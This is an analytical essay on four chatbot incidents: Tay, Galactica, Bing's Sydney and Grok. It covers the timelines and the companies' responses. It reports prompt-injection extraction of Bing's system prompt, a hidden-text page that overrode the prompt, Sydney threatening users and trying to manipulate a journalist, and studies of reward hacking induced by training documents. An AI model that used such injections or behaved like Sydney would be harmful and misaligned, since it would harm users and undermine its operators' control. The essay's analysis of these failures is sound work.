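News reports also differ on what Microsoft deleted. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) says the company removed some of the worst tweets but many extremely inflammatory ones remained. Inquirer reports that most of the messages were gone by the afternoon of 24 March. According to AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), published the same day, Microsoft had removed all the offensive posts.

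The reporters disagreed partly because they were looking at different stages of a clean-up that took hours. The account's totals suggest that Microsoft deleted a minority of the tweets. The total that Twitter displayed on a profile fell when the owner deleted tweets, and Neff and Nagy put Tay's at about 93,000 at the end of April, down from 96,000. Tay had also posted some 4,200 tweets by accident on 30 March, which implies that Microsoft deleted roughly 7,000. This is a crude estimate from two rounded figures, and some of the deleted tweets may have been harmless. AFP could still be right that the offensive tweets had gone, but with tens of thousands left to check, nobody outside the company could have confirmed it.

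The rest disappeared from public view when Microsoft made the account private. Snopes (2016) found on 31 March that the tweets were no longer visible. Anyone who looked up the account after that would naturally have concluded that Microsoft had deleted everything, as one of the researchers on Heinz's list did.

The deletions probably prevented few views of the original tweets. By 6:50 am on 24 March, even Tay's last tweet was six and a half hours old, and with a half-life of 80 minutes it would already have had about 97% of its views. Copies were only starting to circulate. The screenshots posted at 1:56 am, with a joke about Tay turning Nazi in less than 24 hours, appeared in The Verge, in Reuters' report and in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft pulls its AI chatbot* (2016). *How Twitter reacted to Microsoft's racist chatbot disaster* (2016), by the monitoring company Visibrain, counted 133,160 tweets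 about the incident between Wednesday morning and Friday afternoon. The most shared links were to news articles. A large part of Tay's audience, perhaps most of it, therefore first saw the tweets after Microsoft had acted.

Tay also had admirers. Some users accused Microsoft of censoring it and protested under the slogan "Justice for Tay", and people on /pol/ drew it as a young woman in Nazi uniform. Shutting Tay down did not stop another company from reviving the character. Gab, a social network with loose moderation, later launched several chatbots, one of which has Tay's name and profile picture.

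### The accidental return

Tay's account stopped posting after the shutdown but was still connected to software. MSPoweruser reported that people who sent it a private message on 24 March got an automatic reply about getting upgrades at the lab.

Tay started tweeting again on 30 March. It posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, along with a remark about smoking drugs in front of the police. Fortune (2016) embedded a user's tweet about the episode, and the tweet's ID shows that it was posted at 07:22:31 UTC, or 12:22 am in Seattle. Know Your Meme reports 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, which is 280 a minute and nearly three times the average rate on launch day. Microsoft told CNBC that it had put Tay back online by mistake during testing. Nothing in the contemporary reports supports Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues' description of the episode as the launch of a renewed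 version.

These tweets were mostly harmless, but each could reach far more people than a typical reply from the first day. Tay was stuck in a loop of replying to itself, and Twitter put the replies in all of its followers' timelines because they followed both the sender and the recipient. Fortune reported that Tay had more than 200,000 followers.

Five days earlier, Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay instead returned during a routine test, with no malice involved. Microsoft had stopped the chatbot without cutting its access to the account, so the test made it post publicly again. The company could have prevented this by revoking the software's posting credentials and testing on a separate account with no followers. Twitter could also have suspended the account.

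Microsoft made the account private only after the loop. This was a weaker safeguard, because Twitter's private setting hides tweets from strangers but not from existing followers. If another test had gone wrong, Tay could have flooded the same 200,000 feeds. Microsoft never publicly relaunched Tay, and in December 2016 it released a different chatbot, Zo.

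## Closing a demo while the model stays available: Galactica, November 2022

Meta closed the Galactica demo in November 2022 but left the model online for anyone to download, and the files are still there. Closing the demo removed the easiest way to use Galactica, but people with a suitable computer could still run it.

The model came from the team behind Papers with Code, a Meta-owned website that links research papers to their code. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports that the demo site offered literature reviews and lecture notes as well as encyclopedia articles. MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) quotes a launch-day post in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promised that Galactica would generate a paper "with relevant references,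 formulas, and everything".

### What the demo produced

Some of the clearest examples come from people who tried the demo on their own subjects. One appears in a thread on a forum for users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs (Xu, Ebner and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). Johan Commelin asked the demo for an article about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project he had led to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean. The article described a 2007 Xbox 360 game with an alien hero named Rex.

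No one on that forum would have believed this example, but another of Commelin's is harder to dismiss at a glance. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The demo's version, neatly written in Lean's notation, was that if an odd prime *p* divides *aᵖ* + *bᵖ* − *cᵖ*, then *p* divides *a*, *b* or *c*. This is a different statement, and it is false. With *p* = 3, *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, but neither 1 nor 2 is.

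Scientists worried most about errors of the second kind, because only someone who already knows the subject will catch them. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, found that Galactica's explanations of their own fields used the right buzzwords but mixed up related algorithms. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged 85% of an article about himself to be wrong, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that Galactica also cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real researchers.

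The demo also wrote offensive articles on request. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* (2022) reports that the journalist Tristan Greene got it to write an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of being white and papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's content filter let prompts like Greene's through but blocked legitimate subjects such as AIDS, racism and queer theory.

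### What the developers already knew

Little of this should have surprised the team. In *Galactica*, the paper that accompanied the launch, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that language models can blend pieces of information together, which they called hallucination. They also wrote that it was critical to have a way to verify outputs before using such models in production.

Taylor and colleagues had also measured the problem with references. They asked the largest version for the paper that introduced each of 644 machine-learning concepts, and it named the right one 51.9% of the time. It scored 69.1% on 110 concepts from other fields and 36.6% on 1,869 passages from real papers with a reference removed. Galactica still beat the search methods they tested, the best of which scored 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% respectively. But a search system can only return real papers from its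 index, while Galactica composes a title piece by piece and can invent one.

The demo was probably less accurate than these tests suggest. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, said in an interview that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 (Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*). A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, which improved the demo's prose but made its citations worse.

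The published results on bias were reassuring. Given pairs of sentences, Galactica chose the more stereotyped one 60.5% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, while 50% would mean no preference. It also produced less toxic text than other models when it continued other people's sentences. However, those continuations were only 20 tokens long, or about 15 words, so the test could not measure how Galactica would respond when a visitor asked for a whole article praising a prejudice.

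### Two days or three

Most press accounts say the demo lasted three days. In a newsletter, *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says it lasted two (Ng, 2022). The posts on Twitter, which can be dated from their ID numbers as Tay's could, support Ng's figure.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November, 15:55 | Papers with Code announces Galactica | |
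| 15 November, 21:49 | A user sends Meta a screenshot with the comment "not sure this is ready yet" | Just under 6 hours |
| 17 November, 09:50 | Commelin posts the video-game article, with a link to the demo | About 42 hours |
| 17 November, 15:05 | Papers with Code announces that it has paused the demo | About 47 hours |
| 17 November, 17:20 | LeCun comments on the pause | About 49 hours |

The pause notice came about 47 hours and 10 minutes after the launch. Journalists who reported three days either counted Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, or counted to the 18th, when several of them published. MIT Technology Review dates LeCun's comment to three days after the launch, but the comment's ID number dates it to the 17th.

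The demo went offline somewhat earlier. The Decoder reported on 17 November that Meta had disabled it but had not yet commented. If the forum's times are in UTC, as its archive suggests, and Commelin had just generated the article, then Meta closed the demo between 09:50 and 15:05 UTC. That fits Vice's "early Thursday morning".

Because the model had produced falsehoods from the start, time from fault is the demo's full run, 42 to 47 hours. The screenshot of 15 November may not have been the first public complaint, but it was addressed to Meta's AI account, Papers with Code and LeCun. Counting from that post, time from notice is 36 to 41 hours, compared with four and a half for Tay. Meta had less reason to hurry than Microsoft because each new output went only to the person who had requested it.

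### How the outputs reached the public

Galactica's outputs spread only when visitors copied and shared them, and many did so to criticise or make fun of the model. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) collects examples from Twitter, including an article on land squids and a claim that 29 is the highest prime number. Such posts generally warned that the text was false, so readers were unlikely to be misled.

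The copies therefore provide little evidence about the harm that scientists feared, because people shared the outputs that were absurd or shocking. If a student copied a plausible but wrong paragraph into an essay, nobody would have posted a screenshot, and the student might never have noticed the error.

None of the four measures of a chatbot's spread is known for Galactica. Meta has not published the number of visitors or outputs, and Taylor told Lambert only that "so many people were using it". The AI Incident Database entry on the case includes three reports but no count of uses or people harmed. View counts for the critical tweets are also missing, because Twitter did not begin displaying them until a month later.

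Closing the demo broke links that members of the Lean forum had shared, which contained the prompt in the web address and depended on Meta's website. The text the members pasted below the links is still in the forum's archive.

### What stayed online

Anyone could download the model without asking for access, in any of five sizes, from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The team had also published code on GitHub for running it. Some readers nonetheless took the pause notice to mean that researchers would have to request access to the models.

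Hugging Face closed a second, smaller service but left the model's files in place. Its pages can include a box for trying a model in the browser, and the change history of Meta's *galactica-120b* (2022) shows that a Hugging Face employee switched the box off on 18 November.

The models were still on Hugging Face in late July 2026, when Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B*, the page for the largest version, listed 701 downloads in the previous month. One person or automated system can download a model repeatedly, so this figure does not measure the number of users. It also excludes the four smaller versions and any copies hosted elsewhere. The page gives no total since 2022. Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA*, a record of the GitHub code, shows that users had made 276 public copies of the code by May 2025, although the developers had not changed it since March 2023.

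A company can close a website at once because the site runs on the company's computers. A downloaded model runs without them, so Meta could delete Galactica's files from Hugging Face but could not disable the copies people already have. Galactica's licence also permits non-commercial copying and sharing, and Meta cannot revoke it for users who follow its terms.

Other people could also open their own demos. Moreno La Quatra created a page for one on Hugging Face on 17 November, the day Meta closed the official site (La Quatra, *galactica-base-api*, 2022), and at least one more followed. Neither works today, and the surviving pages do not show how many people used them.

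Hardware limited who could run the model themselves in place of the demo. The largest version has 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training produces. At two bytes each, these take up about 240 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The version with 1.3 billion parameters needs less than 3 gigabytes and can run on a laptop, but it performs much worse. In the test with passages from real papers, it supplied the right reference 15.9% of the time, less than half as often as the largest version.

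Meta was more cautious with its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, and required researchers to fill in a form to get access. LeCun said this was because of the hostile reaction to Galactica. About a week later, someone posted a download link for Llama's files on 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Restricting downloads gives a developer some control at first, but a single recipient can end it by sharing the files.

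### Danger to science or casual misuse

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, made the most detailed case against the demo. He expected its text to get into real scientific submissions, where it would be hard to detect. Researchers would then be cited for papers they never wrote, and later papers would repeat the false citations. Marcus feared a huge increase in misinformation, and the linguist Emily Bender objected to looking up facts in any model that has information only about how words are distributed.

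LeCun answered that Galactica was a demo and that scientists should treat it like a driver-assistance system, which helps a driver who stays in charge. He also argued that the long-predicted mass misuse of language models had largely failed to happen. After the pause he wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

LeCun had a point that some of the examples, such as the paper on eating crushed glass, were misuse. Taylor likewise complained that journalists had tested the demo outside its domain. But misuse cannot explain the failures Black and Commelin found. Black had asked about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, and Commelin had asked for an article about a mathematics project, which was what the site invited users to do. LeCun's argument from the past is also weak, because Black was worried about text that nobody would recognise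 as machine-written.

The pause did not fully address Black's concern either. It stopped hurried researchers and students from pasting in a paragraph from the free demo. Someone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still download the model, and would have had more reason than a casual visitor to do so.

In November 2023 Taylor gave a more self-critical account, which Willison (2023) quotes. The team of eight, far smaller than rival teams, was overstretched and "lost situational awareness" at launch. It released a base model, without the further training that makes answers more helpful and inoffensive, "without checks". The team had trusted that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough, and wanted to learn what scientists would ask. By "without checks", Taylor probably meant that nobody had checked whether the model was fit for the public to use, since the results in the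 paper show that it had been tested.

Taylor was less apologetic in the interview with Lambert, where he called the criticism "obviously overblown". He said the team had known a demo might be premature but wanted to collect prompts quickly and catch up with OpenAI.

### A response to criticism

Meta has never cited anyone misled by Galactica or any false paper it helped to produce. The pause notice mentions only community feedback. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave VentureBeat a precautionary reason, saying that the company took the demo down "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Taylor hinted to Lambert at other reasons that would astonish people, but did not feel free to give them. On the public evidence, Meta responded to criticism and to the risk that the critics described.

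That does not make the decision wrong. A false reference could not have passed peer review and appeared in a journal within two days, so waiting for measured harm would have meant keeping the demo open for months. The critics had also pointed to specific, checkable errors. Ng praised the team for responding quickly but thought Meta should have assessed the benefits and harms before the launch, perhaps by giving a limited group access first.

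How much criticism a company will tolerate also depends on its reputation and on what it has promised. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta paused the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also produced confident falsehoods, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, but it stayed online and had 100 million weekly users within a year. Ng and Taylor thought distrust of Meta had made the reaction to Galactica harsher. Pineau described the launch as low-key and blamed the gap between what people expected and what the research could do. LeCun had helped create that gap by promising papers complete with references.

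## Restricting instead of withdrawing: Bing's Sydney persona, February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing chat to outside testers ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within days the chat was insulting some of them. Microsoft had taken Tay offline, but it kept Bing chat running and limited the length of every conversation.

### From the first complaint to the cap

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's public support forum that the chatbot had become rude after a comparison with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". Mollman (2023) could not confirm in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those other people received the following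 February.

The limited preview of the new Bing opened on 7 February 2023, and Microsoft (2023) planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. The next day a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt through prompt injection, a message written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same and on 9 February posted the instructions on Twitter, which included a rule against disclosing the name Sydney.

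Reports of hostile answers soon followed. In an exchange from 12 February that Willison (2023) reprinted, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chat gave the date correctly but insisted that the film, due in December 2022, had not come out yet, and eventually demanded an apology. When Fortune (2023) asked about such replies on 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during a preview. The same day, von Hagen published replies in which the chat called him a potential threat and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." The chat had searched the web and found his tweet about its instructions. Stratechery (2023), a technology newsletter, helped make the quote famous.

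That evening Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours. *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes how, after about an hour, it said its name was Sydney, declared its love for him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Roose interviewed Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about the conversation on 15 February, and the newspaper published the column and transcript on the 16th.

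On February 15, Microsoft published an account of the chat's first week. It conceded that the chat could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions, but said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not encounter it. Microsoft was also considering a tool for starting a conversation over. Two days later, it limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day.

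### Why length mattered

Microsoft attributed the trouble to long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model's tendency to copy users' tone. *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes a message from Mikhail Parakhin, a senior executive responsible for Bing, that describes how these combine. If a user wrote rude or strange things for several turns, the model lost track of who had said what and then began to predict the user's next message instead of answering the last one.

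Both problems are to be expected in a language model, because the system prompt makes up less of the text as a conversation grows. If the developer's instructions are 1,000 words long and each turn adds 150 words, the instructions make up 57% of the text after five turns. After 10,000 words of conversation, roughly the length of Roose's transcript, they make up 9%. This share is only a rough guide to the instructions' influence. A hostile reply also makes another hostile reply more likely, so the problem can get worse as the conversation continues.

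Roose's transcript fits this explanation. His first 15 messages covered the chat's name, its rules, what stressed it and the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", and the answers were mostly cheerful or evasive. His 16th message asked the chat to be as unfiltered as possible, and it gave its first alarming reply, about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. The later cap would have ended the conversation when Roose asked to see the rules. The close match with Microsoft's threshold of 15 questions may not be independent evidence, because the company already knew about his conversation on the day it published that figure.

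Both conversation length and web search contributed to the chat's misbehaviour. Searches could bring tweets and articles about its behaviour into a conversation and affect its later replies, as von Hagen's tweet did, and a cap on turns does not keep such material out. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) reports that the chat began complaining about past news coverage of its errors, then repeatedly insulted the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien.

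Microsoft also stopped the chat from discussing itself. When users asked about its rules or feelings, it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* lists this restriction and the two caps as three changes that users noticed on 17 February. Microsoft also changed the system prompt so that the chat would end a conversation if it disagreed with the user and refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. These changes came so close together that outsiders cannot tell how much the five-turn cap achieved by itself. The ban on certain subjects may have done more than the cap to prevent replies like the ones von Hagen received.

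### How Microsoft loosened the cap

When Microsoft announced the cap, it wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. But a spokesperson also said that 90% of chats had fewer than 15 messages, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy*. The new cap would therefore have interrupted about one in ten chats, since 15 messages is over seven turns even if questions and replies are counted separately.

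Many users wanted longer chats back, and Microsoft started to relax the limits after four days. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* announced the first increase and promised a daily cap of 100, which Digital Trends (2023) reports took effect on 24 February. On 8 March, Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported a limit of eight turns, then corrected it to ten the same day. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) report the next two increases.

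| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

In an interview with Thompson (2023), Roose remembered an earlier cap of about 11 responses, but no such cap appears in Microsoft's announcements. The company eventually allowed 30 turns.

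By the end of March, the cap was again high enough for a user to send all 16 messages that led to the first alarming reply in Roose's transcript. By then, Microsoft was relying on other changes to prevent a repeat. In February, Parakhin had said that Microsoft needed a new version of the system prompt, number 96, before it could raise the cap on turns. The cap gave Microsoft time to make such changes while people kept using the chat.

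### One day, ten days or three months

Microsoft introduced the cap about a day after the *New York Times* published Roose's transcript, but it already knew about the problem before publication. Scott had told Roose on 15 February that the company might experiment with limiting the length of conversations, so the idea was at least two days old by the time the cap came. Fortune's questions had reached Microsoft a day before Scott's comment.

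Microsoft capped the chat ten days after the launch. That is the time from fault for the February product, and the best figure for how long the preview's users were at risk, since the chat opened without a cap and nothing suggests that a later update introduced the fault. If the *Avatar* conversation was the first public report after the launch, the time from notice was at most five days.

Microsoft introduced the cap 86 days after Gupta's complaint. For judging the company's conduct, this interval matters more than the one day because it bears on whether Microsoft listened to its testers. Since the support forum was public, it is also the time from notice on a strict reading. The system changed between November and February, so Microsoft may have been dealing with two related faults. But the complaint was about the same kind of behaviour in a predecessor of the same product, and the company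 could have investigated it before inviting a million people to try the new version.

### What the public saw

Although each conversation was private, many people had access to the chat. In *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I*, O'Brien (2023) reports more than a million users across 169 countries in the first two weeks.

Willison's blog post collecting the strangest exchanges had drawn over a million unique visitors by 24 February, about as many people as had used the chat. The *New York Times* put Roose's story on its front page. Most people who know about Sydney have probably never used it, so their impression depends on what a few users and reporters chose to publish.

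Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told NPR that the bad conversations were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers. That may fairly describe the famous cases, but nobody outside the company can check how many others there were. Microsoft reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If each of a million testers had only one conversation, about 10,000 would have been that long. Many of these may have been harmless, and some short conversations may have gone badly. As with Galactica, the outputs that people shared were probably not typical.

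The screenshots were also hard to verify. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, tried to reproduce several published exchanges by entering the same prompts, but never succeeded. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and Microsoft was updating the service as people tested it. With Tay, reporters could check the tweets on its account while they were still up.

Microsoft's safety filter could delete individual messages, but it acted too late to keep them private. When the chatbot wrote to Roose about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, the filter replaced the text with an error message almost immediately. Roose had already read it, and he described it in his column.

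### The warnings from testing

Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Another forum user had written that the bot should be removed or fixed completely, and a customer service representative did not seem to understand the complaints. Marcus (2023), in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, found another forum complaint, dated 5 December. Willison suspected that Gupta's post was so hard to follow that nobody passed it on to the people responsible for Bing.

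If so, the failure was mundane, and a company could prevent it by giving support staff a list of the products under test and a contact for each. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later gave a less flattering account. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their release. Kokotajlo told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

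Microsoft at first denied having used GPT-4 in India. After the article appeared, it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had approved the test only afterwards. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a *New Yorker* investigation reporting that OpenAI had advised against the test. It is not known whether Gupta was talking to that model or an older one. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but if he is right, the warnings reached people who could have delayed the launch.

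Microsoft's main defence was that only public use could have revealed the problem. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Jordi Ribas, the company's search chief, wrote in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months of laboratory work. This is plausible in general, because a million people will try things that a test team never thinks of, but it is a poor excuse for missing this fault. Roose found it in an evening, without special access or technical skill, and Microsoft could have paid a few people to hold two-hour conversations before the launch. Its own trial in India had produced the same kind of reply.

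Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sympathised with companies that may lose to a faster competitor if they try to anticipate every conversation, but he told NPR that Microsoft's approach was clearly not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. Business Today (2023) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing.

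### Whether the cap cured the fault

The cap kept a popular product available. In the first week, users had given a thumbs up to 71% of the AI-written answers they rated. Most people wanted a search assistant, which rarely needs a long conversation. Taking the chat offline would have denied them that assistant in order to prevent behaviour that mostly appeared in long or personal exchanges. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* argued that even the cap risked spoiling the product.

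The cap was also easy to apply correctly because a program only had to count to five. A filter for hostile or manipulative language has to judge each reply and will get some wrong. According to the available reports, the dramatic conversations largely stopped within days.

But the underlying model could still produce the persona. After the restrictions, Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back that contained instructions in text invisible to human visitors. When Bing read the page, the hidden text overrode its system prompt and Sydney's style returned. A year later, users found prompts that made the renamed service, Microsoft Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such answers in normal use.

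The critics were therefore right that the cap hid the fault without fixing it, although Microsoft had never presented it as a fix. Such a restriction works against accidents but protects much less against people trying to get around it. According to Business Today, Microsoft needed several months of work before people could hold extended conversations without unexpected outbursts. Microsoft did not say in its announcements how often the chat produced hostile replies before or after the changes, so it is hard to know how complete the fix was.

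Restricting the chat was a reasonable choice given what Microsoft knew by 15 February, and the company could have done it that day. It had already identified long sessions as the problem in its post, and a temporary cap would have made little difference to most users. Launching without a cap was a more serious mistake than waiting to add one.

### Sydney in later models' training data

The web text that developers use to train language models now includes a great deal about Sydney. Roose's transcript alone appears in several places, including a philosophy website at Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. In February 2023, Bing's chat could retrieve such material through a web search. Later models can learn it in training and reproduce it without a search.

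In August 2024 a Twitter user known as xlr8harder showed that the largest Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's 405-billion-parameter version, could write a rant about Roose in Sydney's style. As with Galactica, people could download Llama 3.1 and run it themselves, so Microsoft could not stop new Sydney text from appearing. Roose has also written that other chatbots treat him as a threat because of his reporting.

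A model can write in the voice of a character such as Sherlock Holmes without behaving like that character by default. Whether stories about misbehaving AI affect a model's ordinary behaviour is a separate question, which researchers have tested by controlling what goes into the training data.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about the company's model Claude. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering a test instead of writing a program that passes it. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking and another described it as averse to it, but neither contained demonstrations. Models trained further on the first set flattered users more and sometimes tampered with tests. Additional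 training of the kind developers use on real products removed the most severe behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score, which measures such choices, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but did not eliminate them.

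The two experiments make it plausible that a chatbot's published misbehaviour could slightly influence its successors, but neither isolated the effect of Sydney's transcripts, which are a tiny part of any large training set. The models in the second experiment were also far smaller than Llama's largest version. A developer can't remove every copy of the transcripts from the web, but it can filter its own training data, and the drop from 45% to 9% suggests that adding better examples may also work.

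## Reversing an update: Grok on X, July 2025

Microsoft could not quickly remove the fault in Bing's chat, so it limited the conversations in which the fault appeared. xAI traced Grok's fault in July 2025 to a single update that it could reverse, which seemed to make the fault easier to deal with. But the update ran for 16 hours by xAI's account, and some evidence suggests that a milder form of the problem was already several days old by then.

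### From the announcement to the apology

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that people would notice a difference in its answers. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) reports that in June he had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" because it had blamed the right for more of the recent political violence than the left.

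Antisemitic replies appeared that weekend. In a thread about films, a user asked Grok whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into its work. Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the big studios, and cited critics who linked this to progressive content. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates the reply to 5 July, while WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) dates it to 6 July.

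On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to the system prompt it publishes on GitHub, including instructions for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday, citing Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public. Both dates may be right, because xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, so the published version could change before or after the live one.

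The worst posts date from Tuesday 8 July. When a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a TikTok screenshot, it gave the name of an X account, apparently a troll's, that had celebrated the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods, and added an antisemitic catchphrase about the surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that what seems to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, so the woman probably had no connection with the floods. That day Grok also praised Hitler, endorsed his methods and produced violent sexual fantasies about a political commentator.

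xAI gave its times in Pacific time and most reporters used Eastern. The table puts everything in Eastern time, which is three hours ahead.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| 5 or 6 July | Grok gives antisemitic answers about Hollywood |
| 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the published prompt |
| 8 July, about 2 am | The update that xAI later blamed goes live |
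| 8 July, by 3 pm at the latest | xAI's staff notice bad replies |
| 8 July, about 6 pm | Grok disowns its earlier posts in a reply |
| 8 July, about 6:13 pm | xAI stops Grok's text replies on X |
| 8 July, about 7 pm | Grok's account announces that xAI is removing posts |
| 8 July, evening | xAI takes the "politically incorrect" line out of the published prompt |
| 9 July, about 11 pm | Musk launches the next model, Grok 4 |
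| Night of 11–12 July | xAI apologises and explains |

The times for the evening of 8 July come from xAI's apology and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), a report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The 7 pm announcement mentioned deletions and new action against hate speech, but not that Grok had stopped answering in text.

xAI silenced the chatbot on one channel and left it running on others. People could still use Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, and the X account answered some users with images only.

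It is less clear when the text replies returned. LatestLY's *Grok Explains Why It Stopped Replying to Users on July 8* reports complaints from users that Grok had ignored them for more than 12 hours, which would put the return on 9 July at the earliest. Engadget found the account replying again when it covered the apology. The apology begins "Update on where has @grok been", which suggests the absence lasted for most of the time in between.

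### xAI's explanation

When someone writes "@grok" in a post, software collects the thread, adds the developer's instructions and sends everything to the language model. xAI located the fault in this software rather than in the model itself. The update brought back 11 old instructions and added them to the model's input.

xAI then ran ablations, which means removing or changing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. It blamed three lines. Besides the two about offending the politically correct and replying like a human, one told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok would therefore tend to match it.

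The blogger thezvi pointed out in *No, Grok, No* that each hateful reply made another more likely. Bing's long conversations had the same problem, but on X anyone could join in.

According to thezvi, all reports up to 9 July indicated that the private version of Grok was behaving normally. This supports xAI's explanation that the fault lay in the software around the X account and not in the model, although nobody seems to have compared the two versions systematically.

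### Unprompted replies and earlier ones

xAI's explanation has trouble with the replies in which Grok raised the subject itself. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok began mentioning the troll account in other posts unprompted, including one that invoked Hitler. An instruction to match the tone of a thread does not explain why Grok would bring in a subject that the thread did not contain.

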